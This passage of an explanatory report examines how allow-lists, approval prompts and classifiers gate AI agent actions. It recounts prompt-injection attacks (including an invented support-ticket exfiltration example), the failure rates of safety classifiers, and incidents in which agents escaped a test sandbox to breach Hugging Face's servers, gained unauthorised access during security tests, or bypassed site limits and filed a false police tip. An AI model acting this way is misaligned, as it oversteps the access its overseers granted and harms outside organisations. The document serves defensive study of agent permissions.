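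Filters that classify text also fail against attackers who adapt to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past three of the four filters they tested more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time, though they think filters still stop some unsophisticated attacks. Command lists fail for a different reason. Chen and Lin assumed a gate that matches every rule perfectly, so their lists failed only because entries were missing, and someone can at least work out the missing entries for a given machine. A text filter fails because it misclassifies text, and no set of extra entries would fully correct that.

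## How allow-lists for AI agents are built, and what incidents revealed

Designers of agents usually combine several lists, which limit the tools an agent can see, the tools it may call, the arguments a call may contain, the files and network destinations the agent may reach, and the credentials it holds. If a careless entry in one list permits a harmful action, another list may still block it.

### Why the check sits outside the model

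A company could instead explain its rules to the model and rely on it to refuse improper requests. In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested this approach on 15 language models, using eight attacks adapted from a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks probing working agents. Each model faced each attack five times with dangerous tools available, and making the dangerous call even once counted as a failure. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight attacks. The 13 other fully tested models refused between three and six, and the most expensive model, Claude Opus 4.8, refused four.

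Eight attacks is a small sample, and counting the worst of five runs makes the models look weaker than they would in a single run. Still, a company that buys a more expensive model can't assume it will refuse more often. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused an instruction to leak data when the instruction was in a short log, but tried to obey it in every longer one. A content classifier flagged only four of the eight attacks, because the requests were worded like ordinary work and were wrong only in that the person asking had no right to make them.

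Kodathala's system, aiAuthZ, moves the decision to allow or block a tool call to a gateway on a separate machine for which the agent has no password. The gateway blocked every dangerous call the models made. Kodathala acknowledges that this is unsurprising, since the rules denied the caller those tools. The advantage is that the result no longer depends on the model. The check added at most 0.03 milliseconds to model calls that took 1.1 to 12.5 seconds.

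Kodathala also tested the gateway with two agent products that still had their built-in tools for commands, files and web pages. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway.

### From tools to credentials

GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a beta feature that lets companies with code on GitLab's platform control which tools AI agents can use. An administrator can let a tool run without asking, require the user's approval or forbid it. GitLab hides forbidden tools from the agent, so the agent is less likely to make plans that depend on them. The standard settings allow reading and require approval for writing or deleting. But a tool with no rule at any level is always allowed, so the system is not default deny, and a tool that no administrator has considered may start out permitted.

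aiAuthZ denies calls to any tool its rules don't list. For each listed tool, the rules specify which roles may call it, such as owner, member or guest. To establish the role, software on the user's side signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway ties the agent's calls to the user whose signature it last verified. An outsider who writes "the owner has approved this" in an email therefore gains none of the owner's rights.

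Kodathala estimated the value of this identity check by replaying nine case studies. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked arguments but not identity blocked four. In the other five, an impostor requested an action that the real owner was entitled to take, so a gate without the identity check would have had to allow it for both or refuse it for both. The identity check doesn't help when the owner asks the agent to read a document containing planted instructions, because the resulting calls carry the owner's rights.

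In that case the limits on arguments matter most. aiAuthZ rules can restrict file paths, web addresses, message recipients and the amount of data a call may write. In a simulated bank, Kodathala restricted payments to known payees, and the gateway blocked all seven calls that would have served the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment, the first to a new payee, which cut the share of tasks completed without an attack from 100% to 80%. Since one blocked payment caused that drop, the test must have included only about five such tasks, too few to estimate the effect on a real bank's customers. Both models had also resisted every attack in the test without the gateway, so the list reduced task completion but could not improve the attack success rate.

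NVIDIA's red team considers three controls mandatory for coding agents: the agent must not connect to arbitrary sites, write files outside its project folder, or change configuration files anywhere. Users may approve exceptions to the first two, but not to the ban on changing configuration files. Some of these files contain commands that run automatically outside the sandbox, and others contain the agent's own allow-list, which the agent could otherwise widen.

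NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce these controls. A gate that reads tool calls can detect that an agent has started a script, but not what the script does next. The operating system can restrict every process in the sandbox, however it started.

GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* describes a system that restricts file and network access for agents running as jobs on a server. The agent may write to its working folder and to the machine's temporary folder. GitLab previously allowed only one subfolder of the temporary folder. *Allow `/tmp` writes in the SRT sandbox for Duo Workflow*, a proposal on GitLab's issue tracker, argued that language models habitually use the whole folder for scratch work and resort to fragile workarounds when they can't. According to the proposal, widening the entry posed no meaningful security risk. Such habits are hard to foresee, so people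 writing an allow-list will probably have to run the agent and see what breaks.

GitLab's documented restriction on what an agent can read is a deny-list with one entry, the folder that holds the keys for logging in to other machines. NVIDIA recommends, but does not require, blocking an agent from reading anything outside its project folder.

GitLab's network allow-list includes the machine itself, the customer's GitLab site and the service that runs the agent. Administrators cannot remove these entries, but they can add up to 500 approved domains. In "flexible" mode, each project can add more through a settings file, while in "strict" mode GitLab ignores those additions. Strict mode is safer because the settings file is part of the project the agent works on, so an agent that edits the file could widen the list for later runs.

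GitLab also offers a ready-made set of more than 100 domains that developers commonly need, which is off by default. GitLab warns that someone could use these sites to take data out. Many of them host files for the public, so approving one gives the agent access to a site where strangers can hold accounts.

The last layer is credentials, which aiAuthZ can keep on the gateway. The agent refers to each password or key by name, and the gateway inserts the real value only after approving the call. An agent that bypasses the gateway then has no key to use. Kodathala considers this the strongest protection against a bypass, ahead of forcing all outbound network traffic through the gateway or running a program that checks for leftover built-in tools. NVIDIA likewise recommends keeping secrets away from the agent.

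NVIDIA advises companies to combine the lists, with a deny-list taking priority. The company first blocks access to critical files, and no user can override this. The agent may then work freely inside its project folder, except on configuration files, and perform specific listed operations elsewhere. All other actions are denied by default, but the user can approve individual cases.

### An allow-list for sorting support tickets

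Suppose a shop uses an agent to read each new support ticket and send it to the right team. The following invented allow-list would be enough for the job.

| Layer | What the list permits |
|---|---|
| Visible tools | Read ticket, set queue, set priority |
| Who may start a run | The ticket system, when a new ticket arrives |
| Arguments | Only the current ticket; queue is billing, delivery, returns or staff review; priority is normal or high |
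| Files | Read the sorting guide; write nothing |
| Network | The gateway only |
| Credentials | None; the gateway holds a key that can read tickets and change their queue and priority |

The gateway refuses everything else, records the attempt and sends the ticket to staff review as a fallback.

A customer writes in ticket 501 that a lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the ticket and proposes moving it to the returns queue. The gateway confirms that the ticket system started the run, that "set queue" is a permitted tool, that 501 is the current ticket and that returns is an approved queue. It then adds its key to the call and sends it to the ticket server.

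Ticket 502 contains a line telling the agent to open ticket 501 and email its contents to an outside address. If the agent obeys, it first tries to read ticket 501. The agent is allowed to read tickets, but 501 is no longer the current one, so the gateway refuses the call. The agent also has no email tool or other network connection for sending the text. A staff member then finds ticket 502 in the review queue and can see the planted line.

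This job largely meets the conditions for a sound allow-list, because there are few good cases and the gate can match them exactly. A customer can still persuade the agent to mark a trivial complaint as high priority. This false allow does little harm as long as staff only use the queues to find work. But if the shop later pays automatic refunds on everything in the returns queue, the same allow-list entry would let a persuasive customer get money.

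### Permissions that each user sets

The shop can write its list once and use it for every ticket. A personal assistant needs different permissions for each person, and most people won't write a table like the one above. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 systems, nearly all from research papers, that let individual users decide what an agent may do.

Researchers identified three recurring aims across 21 systems. The first is low user effort, so that people don't have to write detailed rules or answer constant prompts. The second is a formal policy, written in a language precise enough to leave no doubt about what it permits. The third is deterministic enforcement, which always gives the same verdict on the same call, as ordinary code does but a language model might not. Twelve systems aimed for low effort, 11 had formal policies and 12 had deterministic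 enforcement, but none combined all three.

The aims conflict because the easiest way to set permissions is to describe them in ordinary words or let a model guess them. The description or guess must then be converted into exact rules, and if a language model does the conversion, its mistakes become part of the policy. Of the 12 low-effort systems, five enforced their policies deterministically and two had formal policies, but none did both. Michael and Roesner still think a system could achieve all three aims. AC4A came close but lacked a concrete formal language, while PRUDENTIA interrupted the user too often.

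The count of systems with deterministic enforcement uses a loose definition, because it includes three that ask the user to decide, and a tired user may approve a request they previously refused. None of the 21 systems had a proof that its enforcement code was correct, and only six clearly let users change or revoke permissions later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026: the Claude chatbot, Claude Cowork, ChatGPT's chat and agent modes, and Codex. Most of them either asked the user repeatedly or let a second model decide. The Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though the tool was set to "Needs approval". The only other settings were to always allow the tool or to block it. Users could not set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode, and the agent opened Gmail freely through it. Codex did make its automatic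 reviewer an explicit setting, which was off by default. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the products' code, and the companies may have changed the products since.

The survey excludes systems that apply one policy to all users, so its findings aren't evidence against a list like the ticket sorter's. Such a list can be formal and deterministic, and one administrator can set it up for every run.

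### When the gate is missing

GitLab's sandbox enforces the administrator's network list, but it depends on a program called Anthropic Sandbox Runtime. If the program is missing or can't create the sandbox, the job runs anyway and GitLab logs a warning. The agent can then reach any destination its host machine can reach, regardless of the network list. GitLab chose this behaviour so that work would continue, but the missing sandbox could go unnoticed for months unless someone reads the log.

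An administrator can turn on a setting that makes the job fail instead, and individual projects can't turn it off. But the setting only checks that the sandbox command is present. A project that supplies its own software image or setup script controls what that command does, and GitLab says it can't guarantee isolation for such projects. It suggests also applying traffic restrictions outside the job, such as a firewall on the host machine.

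The tool rules fail in the opposite way. If GitLab's rules service keeps failing, the agent receives no tools, even though the service allows unlisted tools when it is working.

A gate can also be missing because of an unnoticed mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the tests connected to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth in a set of transcripts it had missed.

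### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment that had a working allow-list. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, mainly an internal research model that it never intended to release. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) describes an isolated environment where the models could connect only to an internal service for installing software packages. That service was flawed and had internet access, and the agents used it to reach the internet.

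OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a fuller history. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and agents that got stuck began to look for the answers elsewhere. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also used the package service to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

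One OpenAI team noticed an agent with forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the leaders who handled a security problem with the package service did not understand what the agents had been doing. The tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in at Hugging Face until 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity.

The agents were trying to complete the task OpenAI had set, not following instructions planted by an outsider. The restriction led some of them to look for another route instead of stopping. OpenAI had deliberately run the test without its products' usual safeguards. It later found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.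 An agent in an ordinary product is therefore much less likely to behave this way, but one with the same abilities could exploit the same kind of entry.

The package service was on the allow-list because the agents needed to install software. In the earlier notation, it belonged to H ∩ A, the harmful items that someone had approved by mistake. Whoever writes an allow-list has to consider everything an approved service can do and reach, not only the reason for approving it.

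GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) argues that people who write network lists usually ask what data could leave through each entry, but should also ask what an agent would gain by taking control of the service at the other end. The second question matters less for conventional software, because a build program only downloads its packages. An agent can work out how to misuse an approved service (InfoQ, 2026), so an entry that was safe for a build program may not be safe for an agent.

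GitLab recommends blocking any functions of a package service that its clients never use, and letting the service contact only the sites that supply its packages. With the second restriction, an agent that took control of the service would have gained much less. GitLab also advises watching the service for unusual traffic and protecting it as if it were on the open internet. GitLab's own sandbox needs the same scrutiny, because the baseline that no administrator can remove includes the customer's GitLab site, a large service with many functions.

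In these incident reports, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic says how many runs an allow-list restricted or how many of those runs escaped, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe as the original four. Those numbers don't give a failure rate for allow-lists either, because the search covered many kinds of run and the four cases had no working gate to fail. Allow-lists that work also rarely lead to a published report, so the known incidents can't show how common failure is.

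### Almost empty allow-lists

After the July incident, OpenAI paused the research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use internet tools. It then examined each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 20 September another model in training got online, which InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) attributes to a wrong setting. OpenAI halted frontier training again and restarted it on 1 October.

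OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes sandboxes, virtual machines that separate the agents' work from the underlying computers, and network barriers that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break out of this isolation. OpenAI also monitors the models' behaviour, because it concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on isolation alone.

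In effect, this is a very short allow-list. After July, OpenAI kept some connections for collecting metrics, keeping logs and checking logins. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, OpenAI's testing agents found flaws in almost every one of these services that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since installed patches and tightened the network restrictions. The finding comes closer to a failure rate than anything else in these accounts, although it counts flawed entries instead of escapes, and OpenAI did not publish the number of services. OpenAI also used more computing power on the search than most attackers could obtain.

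An almost empty allow-list takes a lot of work because the developer has to replace what the list blocks. OpenAI built what Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* calls an "offline world" of stored and indexed web pages. A stored page can't confirm a booking or reject a badly completed form, so OpenAI also has to simulate the sites its agents practise on. It considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most evaluation. It will restore wider access when its safeguards are good enough, but has not said what improvements that requires.

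People also have to keep the isolated environments working. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer cited by InfoCom wrote in September that training needs many resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving the research teams into them. He doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden for a company that did this alone.

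Anthropic has restricted its evaluations in a similar way. The company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of unintended action Claude took on real websites: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, getting around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world effects minimal and the cases much less serious than the four break-ins.

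Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions forbade steps such as logging in or sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. These instructions amounted to an incomplete deny-list. In another test, the same model was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times, expecting a further confirmation page. A gate outside the model that allowed it to read pages but blocked form submissions should have prevented both incidents.

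Anthropic has suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It has also moved some public evaluations offline and dropped others, so outsiders have fewer results to compare with those of other models. Its new tools for detecting and blocking unsafe web actions stopped every reported case in testing, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and the tools may not stop different ones.

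Stored web pages can replace live access during much of training, but customers buy agents to use live websites. As OpenAI gives a model broader access, it relies less on isolating the model and more on the model's alignment and controls in the surrounding system.

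## What allow-lists and approval prompts cost in practice

An organisation that uses an allow-list has to build it, keep it current and put up with the legitimate work it blocks. Many gates therefore send unlisted actions to a person for approval instead of blocking them. This saves some upkeep, but the agent has to wait for an answer, the person has to read the request, and some users get so many requests that they switch the gate off. Hardly anyone has measured the upkeep of lists for AI agents. The best evidence comes from government agencies, which have for years kept allow-lists of the programs that office computers may run.

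### Building a list and keeping it current

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Strategies to mitigate cyber security incidents* rates security measures by effectiveness and cost. An allow-list of programs gets the top rating for effectiveness, but it costs more than antivirus software that uses a deny-list of known malware.

| | Allow-list of programs | Antivirus for known malware | Prompt patching of applications |
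|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Essential (highest) | Limited (lowest) | Essential (highest) |
| Upfront cost | High | Low | High |
| Maintenance cost | Medium | Low | High |
| User resistance | Medium | Low | Low |

These ratings are the agency's judgments from 2017, not sums of money. The agency rated allow-lists as less demanding to maintain than patching, which few organisations would abandon as too much work.

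Much of the effort comes at the start. Eric Chudow of the US National Security Agency told FedTech (2018) that a new allow-list usually needs daily updates during the rollout, but that monthly updates can be enough later. Murugiah Souppaya, a co-author of the NIST guide, added that staff must generate a new list whenever a machine's standard software changes. A coding agent may install packages and write scripts every day, so its list might always need daily updates.

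Sedgewick and colleagues suggest testing the allow-list in a monitoring mode first, so that staff can see what it would block before it blocks anything. They also describe the shortcut of approving a whole folder, so that new versions of its programs need no new entries. But any malicious file placed in the folder can then run, unless only administrators can add files there. The shortcut is especially risky with agents, because an agent that can write to an approved folder can in effect approve its own programs.

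Since July 2022 Australia has required its non-corporate government bodies to meet a set standard on eight security measures, including an allow-list of programs. Since November 2023 the standard has also required a yearly review of the list's rules and a deny-list that Microsoft recommends, because attackers increasingly misuse legitimate programs already on a machine. The Australian Signals Directorate reports in *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025) that fewer bodies met the standard for allow-lists in 2025 than in 2023, and attributes the drop to these changes. Some bodies that had passed under the old standard evidently were not reviewing their lists every year or had no deny-list.

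The only evidence of these costs for AI agents is anecdotal. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Garner Health, a healthcare technology company with 550 employees, found it tedious to curate lists of approved commands by hand. The allow-list check also kept rejecting commands that passed one program's output to another. Anthropic published this account to promote an alternative to such lists, and the account gives no figure for the hours involved.

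### Waiting for an answer

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each person in one group had to approve or refuse every action, which took 142 seconds on average, or about 8 seconds per prompt.

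A second group first wrote rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11, but once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules, the total time saved was too small to be statistically reliable. The saving would probably grow over many days, since people write the rules only once.

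Answering a hundred prompts at 8 seconds each takes a person only about 13 minutes, but the agent may lose far more time waiting for answers. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, told Vorwerck about an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three code changes ready by morning. If the agent had stopped for approval at 10:05 p.m. and nobody had answered, it would have done almost no work that night.

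Supervision is also demanding. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Most said agents reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding.

### What reviewers let through

The delay and effort would be worth it if people caught the dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large test of whether they do. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one routine permission prompt. (Only the text of the prompt changed, so the command never ran.)

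143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic also gave the commands to the classifier that reviews actions in place of the user in Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the fall, but it can't explain the low starting rate. The testers were working in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and some may not have understood the command. Sending fewer prompts would therefore help, but probably wouldn't make people like these good reviewers.

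People did much better in Yan's experiment, where the group that reviewed every action blocked about 60% of the assistant's overreach. They saw only 18 prompts, each describing the action in everyday words. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so the reviewers also had more reason to stay alert than someone reviewing dozens of harmless commands. They also distinguished between actions, with 88% letting the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight but only 21% letting it post publicly that the user was travelling. The 13.6% figure therefore reflects how people were asked and is not a fixed limit on human attention.

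In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed 116 dangerous commands, and the human testers stopped only 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to answer a prompt for every action.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This is consistent with inattention but does not prove it, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Stronger evidence of inattention is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. People evidently do object when asked about the substance of their project, although they may reject a plan because they want something else, not because it is dangerous.

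Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers working on their own projects, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully check the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. It was higher among those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents than among those who did not (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents. The most worrying result for high-risk deployments is that the 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported more unreviewed approvals than the others for six of seven types of action. The survey therefore gives no sign that higher stakes make reviewers more careful. These are self-reports from volunteers, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general, though people seldom exaggerate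 their own carelessness.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as a limited resource. On this view, every unnecessary prompt makes the necessary ones less effective. The paper argues that a gate that sends a person five hundred actions a day to review can produce a worse outcome than one that sends five, even though it involves more oversight.

### How an allow-list erodes into open access

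Suppose a developer permits a coding agent to run one test program and sets the gate to require approval for everything else. The agent writes a short Python script to check a date format, and the developer approves the command to run it. The agent writes another script, then a third, and each needs approval. After a dozen such prompts, the developer adds a rule that permits every command beginning with "python".

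A Python script can read, change or delete any file the developer can, and can send data over the network. The list now has two entries and still appears to deny everything else by default, but a script can do almost anything the list would otherwise block.

Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active Claude Code command-line users had written at least one allow rule for terminal commands. That share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% permit any command and another 43% have rules for Python or similar programs, which permit nearly as much. It does not make clear whether those two figures are shares of all active users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If not, about a quarter of active users have such a rule.

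Other users bypass permission checks altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that does this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files and finds that 80 involved users who had let the agent act without prompts, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 reports, the prompts gave too little information to support a real decision. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script contains. Because the analysis covers only reports of damage, it can't show how often bypassing the checks leads to harm.

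Software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals could speed up the erosion. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so products should not treat it as a wish for automatic approval. Yan suggests turning repeated approvals into a narrower rule that the user must confirm. Someone who keeps approving emails to one colleague could then confirm a rule allowing emails to that colleague, and the assistant would still ask about new recipients.

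People are reluctant to make firm rules even when asked to. In Yan's experiment, participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They chose it most of the time even for reading private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach. When prompted, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that reviewed every action. As a result, people who wrote their own rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than those who had no rules, yet felt just as much in control.

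Yan cannot say why the rule-writers approved more. They may have been less wary because they had already set rules, or the two groups may have differed in some other way, since Yan recruited some of the rule-writers later without random assignment. Excluding the late recruits gave a similar result but left only 16 rule-writers. An "ask" rule leaves the decision to an approval prompt, so the user is as exposed to careless approval as before.

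### Replacing the list with a classifier

If people approve nearly everything and their allow-lists drift towards open access, a classifier may protect them better than prompts or lists. Anthropic has taken this position for ordinary coding work. It made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans from 14 August 2026, and later versions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A project's own settings file can't switch on auto mode or the mode that bypasses checks, so downloading a stranger's project does not weaken the checks.

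Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a system that sorts actions into three tiers. The first is an allow-list of tools that can only read or search, plus any narrow rules the user has written. Auto mode sets aside rules as broad as the one for Python, using the built-in deny-list in which Chen and Lin found a gap. Anthropic acknowledges that any such list will be incomplete.

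The second tier permits all edits to files inside the project folder, on the reasoning that developers keep earlier versions and can undo a bad change. Everything else goes to the classifier, including terminal commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

The classifier first runs a fast filter that is told to block when in doubt and gives a one-word verdict. The model reasons through the case and makes a final decision only if the filter flags the action. The model compares the action with more than twenty rules against things like mass deletion, disabling logs and sending data outside the company, and checks whether the user authorised it. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, so a request to "clean up my branches" does not permit deleting them in bulk.

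The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material it has read. This makes it harder for the agent's arguments to lead the classifier to a bad decision, or for instructions planted in a web page to reach it. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and prompts the user.

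Auto mode is an allow-list with a classifier behind it. It replaces the user's long list of approved commands and the approval prompt for each unlisted command.

### How often auto mode is wrong

In March, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees, or about 40 actions. It let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 invented attempts to steal data.

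The 17% miss rate comes from only about 9 misses among 52 actions. If those actions were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic also used the same 52 actions to tune the first stage, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases.

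The second stage reduces false blocks but lets more overreaching actions through. The fast filter alone would have missed only 6.6% of overreaching actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. By the formula given earlier, if 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, the stricter filter is worth using alone when a dangerous action does more than about 7,800 times as much harm as a false block. Deleting a production database could easily do that much harm. A false block does little harm here, because the agent usually just tries another approach.

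In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this weakness in April with 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling "the stale jobs" on a system where some of the jobs belonged to other people. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (19.8%). Ji and colleagues stress that the 81.0% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they chose cases close to the limit of what the user had authorised. Their test covered only four kinds of task, with one model.

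Some unsafe actions got through because the allow-list exempted them from the classifier's review. More than a third of the actions were edits inside the project folder, which the classifier does not check. When the agent could not find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the record of those files directly, and the allow-list's second tier permitted this. The entry for project files was too broad for a folder that contained live records as well as source code. The classifier also let through 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did check.

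By August, Anthropic had given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It had also added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending secrets outside the company. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the system before and after these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the attacks were ones Anthropic had never seen, so the improvement did not come only from patching known examples. Anthropic did not publish a new figure for overreaching actions like the original 52. The 89% from the tester experiment can't fill that gap, because those commands were clearly dangerous and the hard cases are ambiguous.

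Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, to try 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. However, such attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without any permission checks, so the test can't show how much protection auto mode adds. The testers had also prepared the attacks against an older model, and Nasr and colleagues found that attackers who adapt to a specific filter usually do much better.

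### How far to trust the comparison

Anthropic tested its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It also gives no false block rate for its tester experiment, in which a gate that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The March figure of 0.4% suggests that auto mode is far more selective than that, but it comes from different actions and an earlier version.

Testers working on somebody else's code also don't represent an engineer whose own database is at risk very well. Anthropic's study of real sessions partly addresses this objection. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that the user had not explicitly asked for and that was on the scale of losing production data, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode,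 and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks every action himself when working on production systems. Such choices would make manual approval look more harmful even if it worked well.

Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts that a classifier is better than constant prompts but wants more outside confirmation, and points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. In Willison's example, a malicious software package contains instructions for the agent to download some model files before running the tests. The download command looks like ordinary preparation but steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any classifier could recognise it, and would rather run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could cause harm. This supports keeping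 allow-lists of files and network destinations short, whether a person or a classifier reviews the commands.

In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review important changes to production systems themselves. An experiment in which people missed 86% of dangerous commands raises doubts about this advice. The advice may still be right, because an engineer who chooses to check a few production changes is in a very different position from a tester clicking through dozens of prompts. Yan's results give it some support, but neither experiment had people review changes to a real production system.

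Companies that like auto mode also keep some fixed rules. Engineers at Nuro deny the most dangerous deletion commands, and a manager at Garner Health does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. These lists are short and rarely change, so they take little work to maintain.

### Which costs come from the list

Anthropic's experiment is good evidence against asking people to approve every command, but it did not test a strict allow-list. Such a list would have blocked the dangerous command without asking anyone, provided no entry covered it, but it would also have blocked any routine command missing from it. Neither Anthropic nor Ji and colleagues compared auto mode with a strict allow-list, so their results cannot show which is safer or less burdensome.

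Companies have to build and update an allow-list, and they lose the work it wrongly blocks. The size of both burdens depends mostly on how often the task changes. Approval prompts cause delays, careless approvals and much of the pressure to write broad rules, all of which get worse as the number of prompts grows. A company can avoid most of these prompt-related problems by deciding in advance how to handle unlisted actions, for example by refusing them or handing the whole task to a member of staff.

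The ticket-sorting agent described earlier works this way. Its list needs a new entry only when the shop adds a queue, and staff sort the tickets the agent can't handle instead of approving its requests. A coding agent needs new commands every day, so a strict list would need constant upkeep, and asking staff about each new command would lead them to approve carelessly again. A classifier is more practical for that agent, with a short allow-list to limit the files, network destinations and credentials the agent can reach.

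## Blocking a whole topic first: biology in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, at the time its most capable public model, and blocked it from answering almost any question about biology. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered those questions instead. This was default deny applied to a whole topic. Anthropic let most everyday questions through in August and narrowed the block again in November, but most research questions still go to a weaker model.

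### Why Anthropic blocked the whole subject

Anthropic's earlier models had a deny-list for biology, a classifier that blocked a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic says it was no longer certain this was enough. It had reason to worry about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research, and its models had become better at practical scientific work.

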